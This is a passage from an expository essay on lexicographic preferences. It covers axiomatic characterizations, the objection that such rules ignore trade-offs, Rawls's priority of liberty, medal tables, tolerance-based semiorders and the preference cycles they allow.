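| w | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Attribute k and the attributes in R favour u over v, so u ≻ v. Attribute k and the attributes in L favour v over w, so v ≽ w. Therefore u ≻ w, although k is the only attribute that favours u over w, so k outweighs all the others combined. If the tenant puts bedrooms first, bedrooms are pivotal whatever order we change the attributes in. Under majority comparison of three attributes, the second attribute we change is always pivotal, whichever attribute that is.

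People who find a dictator unacceptable in voting have looked for an axiom to give up. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* describes attempts to weaken Arrow's transitivity requirement, which allowed rules without a dictator but usually led to weaker kinds of dictatorship. Dominance is similar because every attribute has a veto, so x cannot beat y if y is better on even one attribute. But giving one attribute a dictator's absolute priority isn't unfair to the others, because attributes, unlike voters, have no claim to equal treatment.

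### Robustness to losing an advantage

Fishburn's requirement of three levels per attribute is awkward because two are enough to show how a noncompensatory preference compares any two groups of attributes. The Arrow-style proof, however, needs the third. Goswami and colleagues report that Petri and Voorneveld objected to this restriction. Their 2016 paper, *Characterizing lexicographic preferences*, keeps noncompensation but adds a robustness axiom. Roughly, if someone prefers x to y, and many attributes favour x while only a few favour y, then changing one of the attributes that favour x to a tie doesn't make her prefer y.

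This must mean that at least one of x's advantages is dispensable, not that every one is. A lexicographic preference for x can reverse if x loses its advantage on the most important attribute, but if x has several advantages, it can lose any of the others and still be preferred.

The points for a balcony, a garage and a garden show what the robustness axiom excludes. With values of 4, 3 and 2, a flat with a garage and a garden beats a flat with only a balcony by 5 points to 4. If both flats have a garden, the balcony wins by 4 points to 3, and if both have a garage, it wins by 4 to 2. The first flat therefore loses the comparison if it loses either advantage. Counting features satisfies the axiom, because losing one advantage leaves the two flats tied. So robustness rules out some of the preferences that Fishburn's theorem does not exclude when attributes have two levels, but not those in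 which attributes balance.

### Replacing noncompensation with continuity

Goswami and colleagues characterize lexicographic preference without assuming noncompensation. They start with alternatives that have two attributes, each of which can take any non-negative real value, with higher values better. A complete and transitive preference over these alternatives is lexicographic if and only if it meets three conditions.

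The first axiom is strong monotonicity: if x dominates y, meaning it is at least as high on every attribute and higher on at least one, then x is preferred. The second is *mild continuity*: if x ≻ y and the two differ on every attribute, x must still be preferred after sufficiently small changes to either. A lexicographic preference satisfies this even though it is not continuous. For example, if (2, 1) is preferred to (1, 9) because 2 > 1, it is still preferred after small changes to all four numbers.

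Goswami and colleagues call the third condition "inclusion of marginally improved alternatives". It concerns what they call *unhappy sets*. A set is unhappy if every alternative outside it is preferred to every alternative inside it, so it forms the bottom part of the ranking. Suppose a closed unhappy set (one that includes its edge) contains x and y, each better than the other on one attribute. Then it must be possible to improve x slightly on its weaker attribute and stay in the set, and likewise for y.

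A preference for the larger sum of two attributes violates the condition. The set of all pairs with a sum of at most 4 contains (1, 3) and (3, 1), but any increase in the first entry of (1, 3) raises the sum above 4. By contrast, under a lexicographic preference that puts the first attribute first, one closed unhappy set consists of all pairs whose first entry is at most 2. This set contains (1, 3) and (2, 1), as well as the improved versions (1.5, 3) and (2, 2).

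The condition works because, if more of one attribute makes up for less of the other along the set's edge, improving a point on the edge takes it outside the set. Goswami and colleagues prove that the edge of any closed unhappy set containing a pair with both entries positive must be a fixed level of one attribute. They also show that this attribute is the same for all such sets and is the most important one.

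For more than two attributes, the same three conditions apply to every pair of attributes, with the others set to zero. This makes the preference "pairwise lexicographic", but not necessarily lexicographic. The axioms therefore include a fourth condition, *nonreversibility*. If x ≻ y when all but two attributes are zero, raising the other attributes by equal amounts in both alternatives must not change the preference.

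The last step of their proof resembles the three-flat argument for superadditivity. Suppose attribute 1 takes priority over each of the others, and compare (3, 0, 0) with (2, 9, 9). The first beats (2.5, 9, 0) because attribute 1 takes priority over attribute 2, and (2.5, 9, 0) beats (2, 9, 9) because attribute 1 takes priority over attribute 3. With more attributes, we can divide the advantage on attribute 1 into smaller steps, one for each attribute on which the first alternative is worse.

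Goswami and colleagues show that none of their conditions is redundant by finding, for each, a preference that violates only that condition.

| Condition violated | Preference over three attributes |
|---|---|
| Strong monotonicity | Only the first attribute matters |
| Mild continuity | Lexi-max, which compares the largest entries first |
| Marginal improvement | The larger sum is better |
| Nonreversibility | The first attribute has priority. If it ties at zero, the second comes next and then the third, but if it ties at a positive level, the larger sum of the other two wins |

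Under the last preference, (0, 6, 4) beats (0, 3, 8) because 6 > 3. But if we add 1 to the first attribute of both, (1, 3, 8) beats (1, 6, 4) because 3 + 8 > 6 + 4.

For strongly monotone weak orders, noncompensation implies the marginal-improvement condition, but the converse is false. Lexi-max satisfies the condition but ranks (4, 2) above (1, 4) and below (3, 4). In both comparisons (4, 2) is better on the first attribute and worse on the second, so a noncompensatory preference would have to rank (4, 2) the same way in both.

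The marginal-improvement condition is therefore weaker than noncompensation, but it still rules out ordinary trade-offs, in which a small loss on one attribute balances a small gain on another. It is also harder to test. Goswami and colleagues offer an alternative version that replaces it with noncompensation for two attributes at a time, and suggest this may be more practical in experiments.

These conditions are less useful for attributes such as bedrooms, where "slightly more" has no meaning. Fishburn's theorem needs only three ranked levels. *Expanding and confusing space of alternatives* (Goswami, Mitra and Sen, 2022) gives another set of axioms for attributes whose levels have a linear order but need not be numbers.

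### Combining any set of criteria

Another approach starts with the method of combining criteria instead of a finished preference. In *Operators and laws for combining preference relations*, Andréka, Ryan and Schobbens (2002) study a generalised lexicographic rule. A criterion may leave some pairs of options unranked, and the priority order may leave some criteria unranked against each other. Option x is at least as good as y overall if, for every criterion on which x is not at least as good as y, x is strictly better on some higher-priority criterion.

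With weak orders and a complete priority order, this is the ordinary lexicographic rule. With no priorities, it requires x to be at least as good as y on every criterion, so strict preference is dominance. In an intermediate case, the tenant puts bedrooms above both commute and rent but doesn't rank commute against rent. She then ranks D first, B second, and E above A, but leaves C unranked against A and E.

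Andréka and colleagues prove that this rule is the only way to combine preference relations that satisfies conditions similar to Arrow's. The rule includes dominance as a special case, so the result does not imply that one criterion must dominate the rest, which depends on the priorities.

*Priority Product Update as Social Choice* (2007) builds on their work and gives a short proof for two criteria. Each criterion can rank x above y, rank y above x, tie them or leave them unranked, so there are 16 combinations. A method of combining the criteria must satisfy five conditions:

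- Relabelling the alternatives makes no difference.
- The overall verdict on a pair depends only on the two criteria's verdicts on that pair.
- If one criterion ties the pair, the other decides.
- The overall verdict is always one of the two criteria's verdicts.
- If one criterion ever overrules the other, it always does.

Agreement between the criteria settles four combinations, and a tie on exactly one criterion settles six more. The criteria disagree in the other six, and the last two conditions require the same criterion to decide all of them, so that criterion has priority. If it leaves a pair unranked, the pair stays unranked even if the other criterion ranks it. This avoids the earlier cycle among flats A, B and E, which came from treating unranked pairs as ties.

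The note says that the last condition "goes against the spirit of democracy". The condition also comes close to assuming a priority order, because it requires whichever criterion wins one disagreement to win them all. The note's second theorem drops the requirement that the overall verdict come from one of the criteria. Instead, it requires that a unanimous verdict stand and that the overall verdict not change when a criterion moves closer to it. The remaining rules either give one criterion priority or treat both equally, as dominance does.

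### How much noncompensation assumes

An axiom can make a theorem easy to prove by already containing its conclusion. *Lexicographic Preferences over Random Availability Functions* (Lahiri, 2025) gives a clear example. Someone has to choose between two sandwich wagons, either of which may have sold out of some items. Each wagon is described by the probability that each item is available, so the items are the attributes. Lahiri fixes their order of importance in advance and assumes strong monotonicity and "weak independence of worse alternatives". The second axiom applies to wagons x, y, z and w when the most important item on which x and y differ is also the most important on which z and w differ, and the wagons more likely to have it are either x and z or y and w. It requires that x ≽ y if and only if z ≽ w.

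In the proof, let k be the first item on which x and y differ, and let y′ match y on k and x on everything else. Since x and y′ differ only on k, strong monotonicity determines which is better. By the other axiom, y compares to x the same way y′ does. But this axiom already makes the first difference decisive, so the proof only needs to show that a higher probability is better.

Noncompensation is a much weaker assumption, because it does not rank the attributes by importance. If the preference agrees with dominance, three attributes leave six comparisons to settle: three between single attributes, and three between one attribute and the other two combined. Each has three possible outcomes, which gives 3⁶ = 729 noncompensatory rules. Only six of them are lexicographic. With three levels per attribute, requiring a weak order eliminates the other 723, including majority comparison.

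But noncompensation assumes the most controversial part of the conclusion, that the size of a difference never matters. In an earlier version of their paper, Goswami and colleagues remark that the axiom "already has a lexicographic flavor". Someone who thinks a large enough saving on rent should make up for an extra minute's commute will reject the axiom, so the theorem gives her no reason to change her mind. The theorem is more informative for someone who already wants to ignore the size of differences but hopes to treat all the attributes equally, because it shows that she cannot do that and still rank every combination of levels consistently.

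Noncompensation also requires the relative importance of the attributes to be the same in every comparison. The tenant with conditional priorities violates this requirement, because rent outweighs commute when she prefers D to F, but commute outweighs rent when she prefers C to E. The sizes of the differences never influence her, so ignoring size is not enough to justify the axiom.

Having no information about amounts does not force a preference to be lexicographic. Suppose a tenant has only three inspectors' rankings of the flats, on noise, damp and light. She could add up each flat's positions in the three rankings, which gives a weak order without measuring anything. This violates noncompensation because being two places ahead counts for more than being one place ahead. The drawback is that her preference between two flats can depend on other flats. If new flats enter the damp ranking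 between them, the gap in damp grows and can reverse her preference, even though neither flat has changed.

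## The objection that the rule ignores trade-offs

The usual objection to lexicographic preference is that it refuses all trade-offs. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A lexicographic preference lets any advantage on the most important attribute, however small, outweigh any advantage on the others.
2. For most attributes, some losses are so small that a large gain elsewhere would make up for them.
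3. Therefore a lexicographic preference ranks some alternatives wrongly.

Suppose a tenant ranks flats by floor area and uses rent to break ties. Flat P has 70.1 square metres and costs 1500 a month. Flat Q has 70.0 square metres and costs 700. P is larger by less than the area of a sheet of A3 paper, but she has to rank it above Q, and would have to even if Q were free.

Premise 1 follows from the definition of the rule, so a defender has to deny premise 2 or the step to the conclusion. The objection also needs a standard for what counts as ranking "wrongly". If the tenant really does prefer P after thinking about it, the ranking describes her correctly, and a critic can only call her preference odd. The objection has more force against people who use the rule to work out what they want or to advise others, because most tenants who ended up with P this way would wish they had taken Q.

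Goswami and colleagues think refusing trade-offs is unreasonable mainly because of what the rule requires when differences are marginal. If Q had only 40 square metres, many people would pay 1500 for P.

### Ties that almost never happen

A finely measured floor area leaves the lower attributes with almost no effect on the ranking, just as rent did in the ranking of the five flats. Twenty flats form 190 pairs. If their areas are spread evenly between 50 and 90 square metres and the letting agent records whole square metres, there are 41 possible levels, and on average between four and five pairs tie. With areas recorded to a tenth of a square metre, there are 401 levels, and the average falls to about half a pair. Even if rent is the tenant's second priority, her ranking will be nearly the same as that of someone who doesn't care about rent.

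The philosopher John Rawls faced the same problem when he ranked principles of justice. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) calls the ranking a "lexical order" because he finds "lexicographical" too cumbersome. A society has to satisfy the first principle before it moves on to the second. Rawls warns that later principles will never apply unless the earlier ones set definite requirements that a society can meet. If the first principle were to maximise total well-being, a society could always pursue more of it and would never reach the later principles.

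A preference for more floor area can never be fully met, since a slightly larger flat is always imaginable. Many flats meet the requirement "at least two bedrooms", so the tenant can then compare their rents. Rawls's remedy is therefore to apply the rule only to requirements that can be met in full, and not to attributes of which more is always better. Such cut-offs have their own difficulties.

### Errors of measurement

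Floor areas on a letting agent's list are never exact. Suppose each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3 square metres. A flat that is really 0.1 square metres larger than another will then measure smaller about 41 per cent of the time. A rule that compares floor area first will rank the two flats in the wrong order just as often, even if their rents differ by 800.

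This version of the objection does not need premise 2, so it should concern even a tenant who refuses all trade-offs. If two flats have the same area, she must take the cheaper one under her own rule. But with random measurement errors, the two readings will rarely be identical, and about half the time the more expensive flat will have the higher reading, so she will pay more for no extra space.

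An error in the measured area matters much less to a tenant who weighs area against rent. If she values a square metre at 20 a month, an error of half a square metre shifts the comparison by 10 a month, which cannot reverse a difference of 800.

Rounding makes these reversals rarer but doesn't eliminate them. If the agent rounds to whole square metres, flats of 69.4 and 69.6 square metres are listed as 69 and 70, and the second ranks higher whatever the rents. But errors don't change the order when the gap on the top attribute is much larger than the error.

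### No finite price

Keeney and Raiffa (1993), in *Tradeoffs Under Certainty*, a chapter of a textbook first published in 1976, treat choice among conflicting objectives as a question of how much of one objective a person would give up to improve another by a fixed amount. They criticize advocates who demand the best for everybody in every way at once. The lexicographic tenant knows exactly what she would sacrifice, so she does not make that mistake. But whatever her current rent and floor area, she would not give up any floor area, however large the saving, and would pay any rent for a little more.

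A series of small trades can therefore raise her rent a lot for little extra space. If she is offered flat Q at 700 a month, and then repeatedly offered another tenth of a square metre for another 100 a month, she accepts every time. After ten rounds she is paying 1700 for 71 square metres, which is an extra 1000 a month for one extra square metre.

The consequences are worse if she can rent as much space as her income allows. Suppose rent is 20 per square metre a month, her income is 2000 a month, and she ranks floor area above everything else, including food. She rents 100 square metres and eats nothing, because any money spent on food would leave her with less space. If the rent rises to 25 per square metre, she rents 80 square metres and still eats nothing. Nobody lives like this, which is strong evidence for premise 2 when the attributes are floor area and food.

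The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen drew the opposite lesson from lexicographic orderings. Georgescu-Roegen (1954), in *Choice, Expectations and Measurability*, discussed wants as an alternative to utility and examined their structure. According to Stahn (2006), in *Ordre lexicographique, besoins et préférences dans l'œuvre de Georgescu-Roegen*, Georgescu-Roegen relied heavily on lexicographic ordering to attack utility theory by rejecting its Archimedean axiom. Roughly, the axiom means that no good is infinitely more valuable than another, so enough of a lesser good can always make up for a loss of a greater one. Georgescu-Roegen was thus denying premise 2, although Stahn thinks he never finished the argument.

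Some wants do seem to come in a hierarchy. For someone dying of thirst, no number of extra rooms would make up for the lack of water. Once she has enough to drink, though, more water no longer takes priority over everything else. A hierarchy of wants therefore supports giving priority to having *enough* of something, but it does not justify the tenant's going hungry to gain her hundredth square metre.

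### How the attributes are divided and recorded

The tenant's ranking of P and Q also depends on how the agent rounds their areas. She ranks P first if the agent lists areas to a tenth of a square metre, but if the agent rounds to whole square metres, both flats have 70 and she ranks Q first because it is cheaper. For a tenant who values a square metre at 20 a month, the same rounding changes the comparison by only 2 a month.

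Dividing an attribute in two can have a similar effect. Consider two flats that are alike except in their monthly bills.

| Flat | Rent | Heating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 900 | 150 | 1050 |
| S | 905 | 60 | 965 |

A tenant who treats rent and heating as separate attributes, with rent first, prefers R to S because it saves her 5 on rent, even though she pays 90 more for heating. If she treats the total as a single attribute, she prefers S, which is 85 cheaper. Grouping consecutive criteria doesn't change the ranking if they are still compared lexicographically within the group, but adding the bills together lets a saving on one offset a higher charge on the other.

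A defender can reply that the tenant cares about money, not about rent as such, so she should have treated rent and heating as a single cost. That is a good answer in this case, but it explains the ranking by a poor choice of attributes, which means the rule is only as good as that choice. Adding the two bills together also trades rent against heating, one for one. Floor area involves a similar trade-off, because it treats a square metre of hallway as being as useful as a square metre of bedroom. So even a strictly lexicographic tenant may be making trade-offs within her most important attribute.

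### When no difference is marginal

Goswami and colleagues defend the rule for people who never face a negligible difference like the tenth of a square metre between P and Q. They compare two Samsung phones on sale in Canada. The Galaxy A51 cost $479.99 and had 64 GB of storage and a 48-megapixel camera. The Galaxy A71 cost $599.99 and had 128 GB of storage and a 64-megapixel camera. For many buyers, none of these differences is negligible. They find the same pattern on Amazon and Expedia, where faster delivery or a shorter flight often comes at a noticeably different price. They add that the pattern does not always hold, and that people disagree about which differences are negligible.

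Someone who gives this reply accepts both premises and denies only that the conclusion matters in practice, because the phones that the rule misranks are not available. They therefore concede that the rule would be wrong as a ranking of every possible phone, and the reply can fail when a new model appears.

The rule can also go wrong when the difference on the top attribute is substantial. Suppose a buyer puts price first, but would pay up to $150 extra for the A71's storage and camera. The rule gives her the A51 because it is $120 cheaper, but she would rather have the A71. For the rule to be safe, the smallest difference on the top attribute has to be worth more to her than everything the lower attributes can offer against it. The place-value weights met the same condition. When it holds, a buyer who follows the rule will choose the same phone as one who weighs up all three attributes,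 with less effort.

Their other example is a choice between two savings accounts at the State Bank of India. The regular account requires identity documents and has no maximum balance. The "small" account relaxes the document requirement but caps the balance at 50,000 rupees. A poor customer in a rural area may find the documents difficult to obtain and will probably never reach the cap. A customer with a well-paid job can produce the documents easily but would find the cap a serious nuisance.

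This case is weaker support than it looks, because almost any sensible rule would give the same answers. The poor customer gains something important from the small account and gives up almost nothing, and the same is true of the salaried customer with the regular account, so each choice is close to simple dominance. A better test would be a customer who found both the documents and the cap a real burden and had to decide which was worse.

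### Liberty before wealth

Some priorities are meant to be absolute. A person who would not betray a friend for any sum of money rejects the trade-off deliberately. Rawls finds such lexical orderings, mostly implicit, in the history of moral philosophy. Francis Hutcheson held in 1755 that pleasures of a higher kind may be worth more than those of a lower kind, however intense and lasting the lower ones are, and John Stuart Mill held a similar view. For values like these, a defender of the rule can deny premise 2 outright.

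Rawls applies the idea to social institutions. His first principle of justice requires equal basic liberties, and his second regulates social and economic inequalities. The first has lexical priority, so a society may not exchange basic liberties for greater wealth. This ordering appeals to Rawls because nobody has to weigh the principles against each other. He argues that "the means of rational discussion have come to an end" if people assign different weights and cannot explain them.

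Rawls concedes that a lexical order "appears to offend our sense of moderation and good judgment." He also says that in general it cannot be strictly correct, though it may be an illuminating approximation under special but important conditions. Elsewhere in the book, he calls it "inhuman" to pursue one end, such as power or possessions, without moderating it for the sake of any other. He would therefore agree with the critic about floor area.

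Rawls argues for liberty through a thought experiment in which people choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents or beliefs. He gives several reasons why they would put liberty first.

- They may turn out to have a religion or some other fundamental commitment, and they want to be free to follow that particular one, whatever it is.
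- They want to remain free to revise their aims, and they care about this more than about the means of pursuing any particular aim.
- They need self-respect. Everyone can have the same liberties, but not everyone can have a higher income than most other people. If status depended on income, one person's gain would be another's loss.

Rawls also limits the priority to societies in which people can effectively exercise their liberties. Before that point, a society may restrict liberties if this is needed to reach conditions in which everyone can enjoy them.

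The economist John Harsanyi, a utilitarian, objected to both the rigidity and the conclusion. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) argues that economic growth in a poor country may require a strong government and perhaps some curtailment of civil liberties. He asks what entitles a philosopher to rule that "no amount of economic and social development, however large," could justify even a small curtailment. In his view, the right policy depends on the balance of advantages and disadvantages. He accepts that this leaves utilitarians with vague answers, on which well-informed people may disagree, but thinks the vagueness reflects the real complexity of moral problems.

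Rawls's limit on the priority of liberty answers part of Harsanyi's objection, since it allows some restrictions on liberty in poor countries. But Rawls accepts these restrictions only if they lead to liberty that everyone will eventually enjoy, while Harsanyi counts prosperity as a gain in its own right. They disagree most sharply about rich societies, where Rawls allows no exchange of liberty for prosperity.

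Rawls's reasons support a strong priority for liberty better than an absolute one. His argument from religion concerns commitments that people could hardly bear to give up, but many restrictions on liberty are far milder, such as a limit on how late a demonstration may use loudspeakers. His argument from self-respect is against *unequal* liberty, and if everyone gave up the same small freedom, nobody would have a lower status than anyone else. The economist Kenneth Arrow also questioned whether the priority of liberty follows from Rawls's general approach, and he raised the same doubt about Rawls's rule for distributing goods.

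A society may also never be able to satisfy the first principle. Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Fall 2024* (2024) gives Rawls's final wording, which calls for "the most extensive total system of equal basic liberties" that everyone can share. If a society can always extend liberty a little further by giving up something else, liberty is like floor area, and the second principle never comes into play. To avoid the problem he himself warned about, Rawls needs liberty to be something a society can provide in full.

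The second principle contains another strict priority, among people. *On the Lexical Ordering of Social States According To Rawls' Principles* (Moldau, 1992) describes it as a rule under which even a tiny loss to the least prosperous classes outweighs any gain to the better off. Its more specific form is leximin applied to people, starting with the worst-off. Harsanyi gives the example of a doctor with enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with the drug. Priority for the worse-off gives the drug to the cancer patient, but Harsanyi thinks that utilitarianism and common sense both favour the patient it would restore to health.

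Rawls replied that his principle was meant for society's basic institutions, not for small-scale decisions such as a doctor's. If so, premise 1 doesn't apply to the case, because the principle doesn't rank the doctor's options at all. Harsanyi answered in a postscript that the example is easy to enlarge. A health service has to decide whether to give priority to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, and in a major country that choice affects several hundred thousand people. The enlarged example is harder for Rawls to dismiss, although he could still say that health policy is less basic than the constitution or the economic system.

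Rawls and Harsanyi also disagreed about how much counterexamples prove. Rawls expected every theory to be mistaken somewhere and wanted to know which was the best approximation overall. Harsanyi agreed that their theories would usually recommend the same policies, so he thought the comparison had to depend on the cases where they differ. His point is sound for choosing between the theories, but Rawls's matters more to someone who wants a workable rule and can tolerate a few bad results.

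### Gold medals first

Olympic medal tables usually rank countries by gold medals, then by silver, then by bronze. These six countries were among the top ten at the 2024 Summer Games in Paris.

| Place | Country | Gold | Silver | Bronze | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | 40 | 44 | 42 | 126 |
| 2 | China | 40 | 27 | 24 | 91 |
| 6 | Netherlands | 15 | 7 | 12 | 34 |
| 7 | Great Britain | 14 | 22 | 29 | 65 |
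| 9 | Italy | 12 | 13 | 15 | 40 |
| 10 | Germany | 12 | 13 | 8 | 33 |

Silver medals break the tie between the United States and China, and bronze medals break the tie between Italy and Germany. The Netherlands finished above Great Britain because it won one more gold, although Great Britain won nearly twice as many medals. A points system would produce the same order only if one gold were worth more than Great Britain's 15 extra silvers and 17 extra bronzes combined. Ranked by total medals, Great Britain would be third.

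Hardly anyone values a gold medal that highly, but a newspaper can print the table without doing so. It can accept both premises and still deny the conclusion, because it is following a convention for ordering countries, not judging which did better overall. Readers can check the order at a glance, and nobody has to settle how many bronzes equal a silver, a question in which every country would have a stake.

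Using lower attributes only to break ties is even less open to this objection. If a sponsor had promised a prize to the country with the most gold medals, counting silvers would have been a reasonable way to choose between the United States and China, which tied on golds. A critic could object to basing the prize on gold medals alone, but not to using silvers to break the tie.

Under both defences, the ranking is not a guide to overall merit, so neither works when someone uses it as one. For example, a sports ministry might have to choose between funding a programme that is expected to win one gold medal and one that is expected to win fifteen silvers. If it chooses the first only because that would put the country higher in the medal table, it is treating the convention as a preference, and the trade-off objection applies in full.

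## Counting small differences as ties

Two changes to the rule keep the priority order but ignore the trivial differences that make the trade-off objection most persuasive. The first groups the levels of an attribute in advance and treats levels in the same group as equal. The second compares alternatives two at a time and counts a difference only if it exceeds a fixed tolerance. Grouping always gives a weak order, but a tolerance can produce a preference cycle.

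### Fixed bands

Suppose the tenant who puts floor area first and rent second divides areas into bands five square metres wide. One band covers areas of at least 65 but less than 70 square metres, and the next covers areas of at least 70 but less than 75. She treats flats in the same band as equal in area and takes the cheaper one. Flat P has 70.1 square metres and flat Q has 70.0, so they fall in the same band, and she now prefers Q, which costs 800 a month less.

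Because the bands give a weak order, she can still use a stable sort, first by rent and then by band number, ⌊area/5⌋.

Bands separate flats of nearly equal area when a boundary falls between them. If Q had 69.9 square metres, it would fall in the lower band, and she would pay 800 a month more for an extra 0.2 square metres. Yet she would treat flats of 70.0 and 74.9 square metres as equal in area. Moving the boundary to 68 would put P and Q in the same band, but it would separate a flat of 67.9 square metres from one of 68.0. Every boundary has areas just above and just below it, so no choice of bands avoids the problem.

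Wider bands separate nearly equal flats less often. If areas are spread evenly, two flats that differ by 0.1 square metres fall into different bands 10 per cent of the time when the bands are one square metre wide, and 2 per cent of the time when they are five square metres wide. But the wider bands can also count flats as tied when they differ by nearly five square metres.

The tenant could instead put the boundaries where the current list has gaps. If the flats on the list measure 52, 53, 61 and 62 square metres, a boundary at 57 separates no close pair. But if the list has a flat of every whole size from 52 to 62, there is no gap, and keeping every close pair together would put all eleven flats in one band, although the largest is ten square metres bigger than the smallest. Her ranking of two flats would also depend on the rest of the list, because new flats could fill a gap and merge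 two bands.

### A satisfactory level

In 1964 the Filipino economist José Encarnación proposed giving each criterion a satisfactory level, beyond which further improvement does not count. If uᵢ(x) measures how well x does on criterion i, and uᵢ* is the satisfactory level, the rule replaces uᵢ(x) with

vᵢ(x) = min(uᵢ(x), uᵢ*)

and compares these capped scores lexicographically. A tenant satisfied with 60 square metres gives both P and Q a score of 60, so she chooses Q for its lower rent. The cap serves the same purpose as Rawls's advice to give priority only to requirements that can be met in full. Ranking by a capped score is still a weak order, so the tenant can sort by it.

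The cap helps only above the satisfactory level. Below it, the tenant still prefers 50.1 square metres at a rent of 1500 to 50.0 at 700, and she will pay any amount to reach the cap by moving from 59.9 to 60. Above it, she gives extra space no value, so she is indifferent between flats of 60 and 90 square metres at the same rent. She can correct this last fault by adding uncapped floor area as a final criterion.

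Encarnación, in *Fertility Behavior and Labor Force Participation*, applied the idea to couples deciding how many children to have and how much paid work the wife should do. Let C be the number of surviving children, X the couple's consumption and t the wife's hours of paid work. The couple compares three scores in order:

- U₁ = min(C, C₀), where C₀ is the number of children they would choose if health did not limit it
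- U₂ = min(X, g), where g is a minimum standard of living that depends on family size and the wife's education
- U₃ = u(X, C, t), an ordinary utility function

Children and consumption count again in U₃, where the couple can trade them off against each other and against time. Strict priority therefore applies only up to the satisfactory levels.

In this model, poor health keeps the poorest couples from having as many children as they want, so their families grow as income and education rise. Above a threshold, couples choose freely, and more education tends to reduce the number of children. In a sample of 3166 Philippine households from 1968, Encarnación found thresholds at about six years of schooling and an income near the minimum wage.

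These results are evidence for thresholds, but only weak evidence for lexicographic preference. Encarnación first derives the same behaviour from an ordinary utility function with constraints on health and living standards. The priority order matters mainly for couples too poor to meet both goals, and Encarnación assumes these couples put children before the minimum standard of living.

Fabella and de Dios (2001), in *Jose Encarnación*, apply the theory to university staff who earn more outside the university. Such staff do the minimum required teaching and research, then maximise outside earnings. Fabella and de Dios add that Encarnación's work on lexicographic preferences never gained a significant following. In 1987 Encarnación proposed another version, in which a criterion decides between two alternatives only if they differ significantly on it. Unlike the capped rule, this version allows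 intransitive preferences.

### A tolerance, and the cycle it allows

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, studied a rule of this second kind, the *lexicographic semiorder*. With two attributes and a tolerance ε on the first, the rule is:

- If x₁ and y₁ differ by more than ε, the alternative with the better level on attribute 1 is preferred.
- If they differ by ε or less, the alternative with the better level on attribute 2 is preferred.

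With more attributes, each can have its own tolerance, and the first attribute on which the difference exceeds the tolerance decides.

Tversky gives the example of an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. She treats two applicants as equally intelligent if their IQ scores differ by less than 3 points, and then chooses the more experienced one.

A tolerance handles measurement error better than bands do. Suppose two flats have the same floor area, and the measurements have the same random errors as before, with a standard deviation of 0.3 square metres. The readings will differ by more than a tolerance of one square metre only about 2 per cent of the time, but they will fall in different bands about a third of the time if the bands are one square metre wide.

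But the rule can produce a cycle. Suppose an employer compares three applicants by test score and then by years of experience, with a tolerance of 3 points on the test.

| Applicant | Test score | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 1 |
| y | 8 | 2 |
| z | 6 | 3 |

The scores of x and y differ by 2, which is within the tolerance, so she prefers y to x for the extra year of experience. She prefers z to y for the same reason. But the scores of x and z differ by 4, more than the tolerance, so she prefers x to z. Her preferences form the cycle y ≻ x ≻ z ≻ y.

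The earlier proof that lexicographic preferences are transitive fails here because it requires ties on each criterion to be transitive. As with the cups of coffee, x ties with y on the test and y ties with z, but x does not tie with z.

The rule is still noncompensatory in Fishburn's sense. The employer would be indifferent between scores of 10 and 8 if experience were equal, so neither x nor y counts as better on the test. Fishburn's theorem does not apply to the rule, because the rule does not give a weak order.

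### What happens when a program sorts a cycle

No list can agree with all three of the employer's comparisons, because whichever applicant she puts first loses to one of the others. A sorting program will still produce a list, but the list may depend on the starting order.

*Insertion sort*, for example, takes the items one at a time. It puts each new item at the bottom of the sorted part of the list and moves it up past every item it beats, stopping at the first one it does not beat. With the employer's comparisons, it gives these results:

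| Starting order | Sorted list | Comparison the list violates |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | y, x, z | z beats y |
| y, z, x | z, y, x | x beats z |
| z, x, y | x, z, y | y beats x |

Any of the three applicants can come first. In the first row, z stops below x, so the program never compares z with y. Skipping that comparison would be safe if preferences were transitive, because y beats x and x beats z, so y would also beat z. Here z beats y, but the sort leaves z two places below y.

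Sorting on one attribute at a time does not help. Sorting by experience gives z, y, x. If the employer then uses insertion sort on the test scores and counts differences of up to 3 points as ties, y stays below z and x stays below y. This leaves x below z, although x scored 4 points more than z.

With fixed bands the program always gives a consistent list, but the ranking depends on where the bands start.

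| Bands of test scores | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6–8, 9–11 | x ≻ z ≻ y |
| 5–7, 8–10 | y ≻ x ≻ z |
| 4–6, 7–9, 10–12 | x ≻ y ≻ z |

Each of these rankings reverses at least one comparison made with a tolerance. In the first, x ranks above y because their 2-point difference crosses a boundary.

### Choosing one alternative from several

An employer who wants only one applicant can make her choice independent of the starting order by using the procedure studied in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2012). She applies one criterion at a time to everyone still in the running and eliminates any applicant whom another beats by more than the tolerance. On test scores, she eliminates z, whom x beats by more than the tolerance, but keeps x and y because their scores are too close. She then compares x and y by experience and hires y.

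Her choice still depends on who else has applied. If x, whom she was not going to hire, withdraws, z's score is close enough to y's that she compares their experience and hires z instead of y.

Manzini and Mariotti show that if the criteria can be anything and the alternatives can be listed, this procedure can produce every pattern of pairwise choices, including any cycle. Three levels per criterion (good, neutral and bad) are enough. Good beats bad, but neutral ties with both because it is within the tolerance of each.

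Each alternative has its own criterion, which rates that alternative good, every alternative that loses to it bad, and the rest neutral. If someone chooses x over y, the criterion for x rates x good and y bad, so it eliminates y. No other criterion eliminates either of them, because the criterion for y rates y good but x only neutral, and the criterion for any third alternative rates neither of them good.

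Tversky thought the lexicographic semiorder "likely to be too restrictive in many contexts". That judgment is compatible with this result, because Tversky had in mind a few fixed attributes, such as intelligence and experience, while this construction uses a new criterion for every alternative. But the result means that pairwise choices can never refute the general model, so experimenters can test it only by specifying the attributes in advance.

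Choices from larger sets can refute the claim that someone eliminates options by applying criteria in a fixed order. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee and tea over juice, but chooses coffee when all three are available. The first criterion that eliminates anything from the full set cannot eliminate tea, which wins both of its pairs, or coffee, which is the final choice. So it eliminates only juice. The person then chooses tea from the remaining two, which contradicts the choice of coffee from all three.

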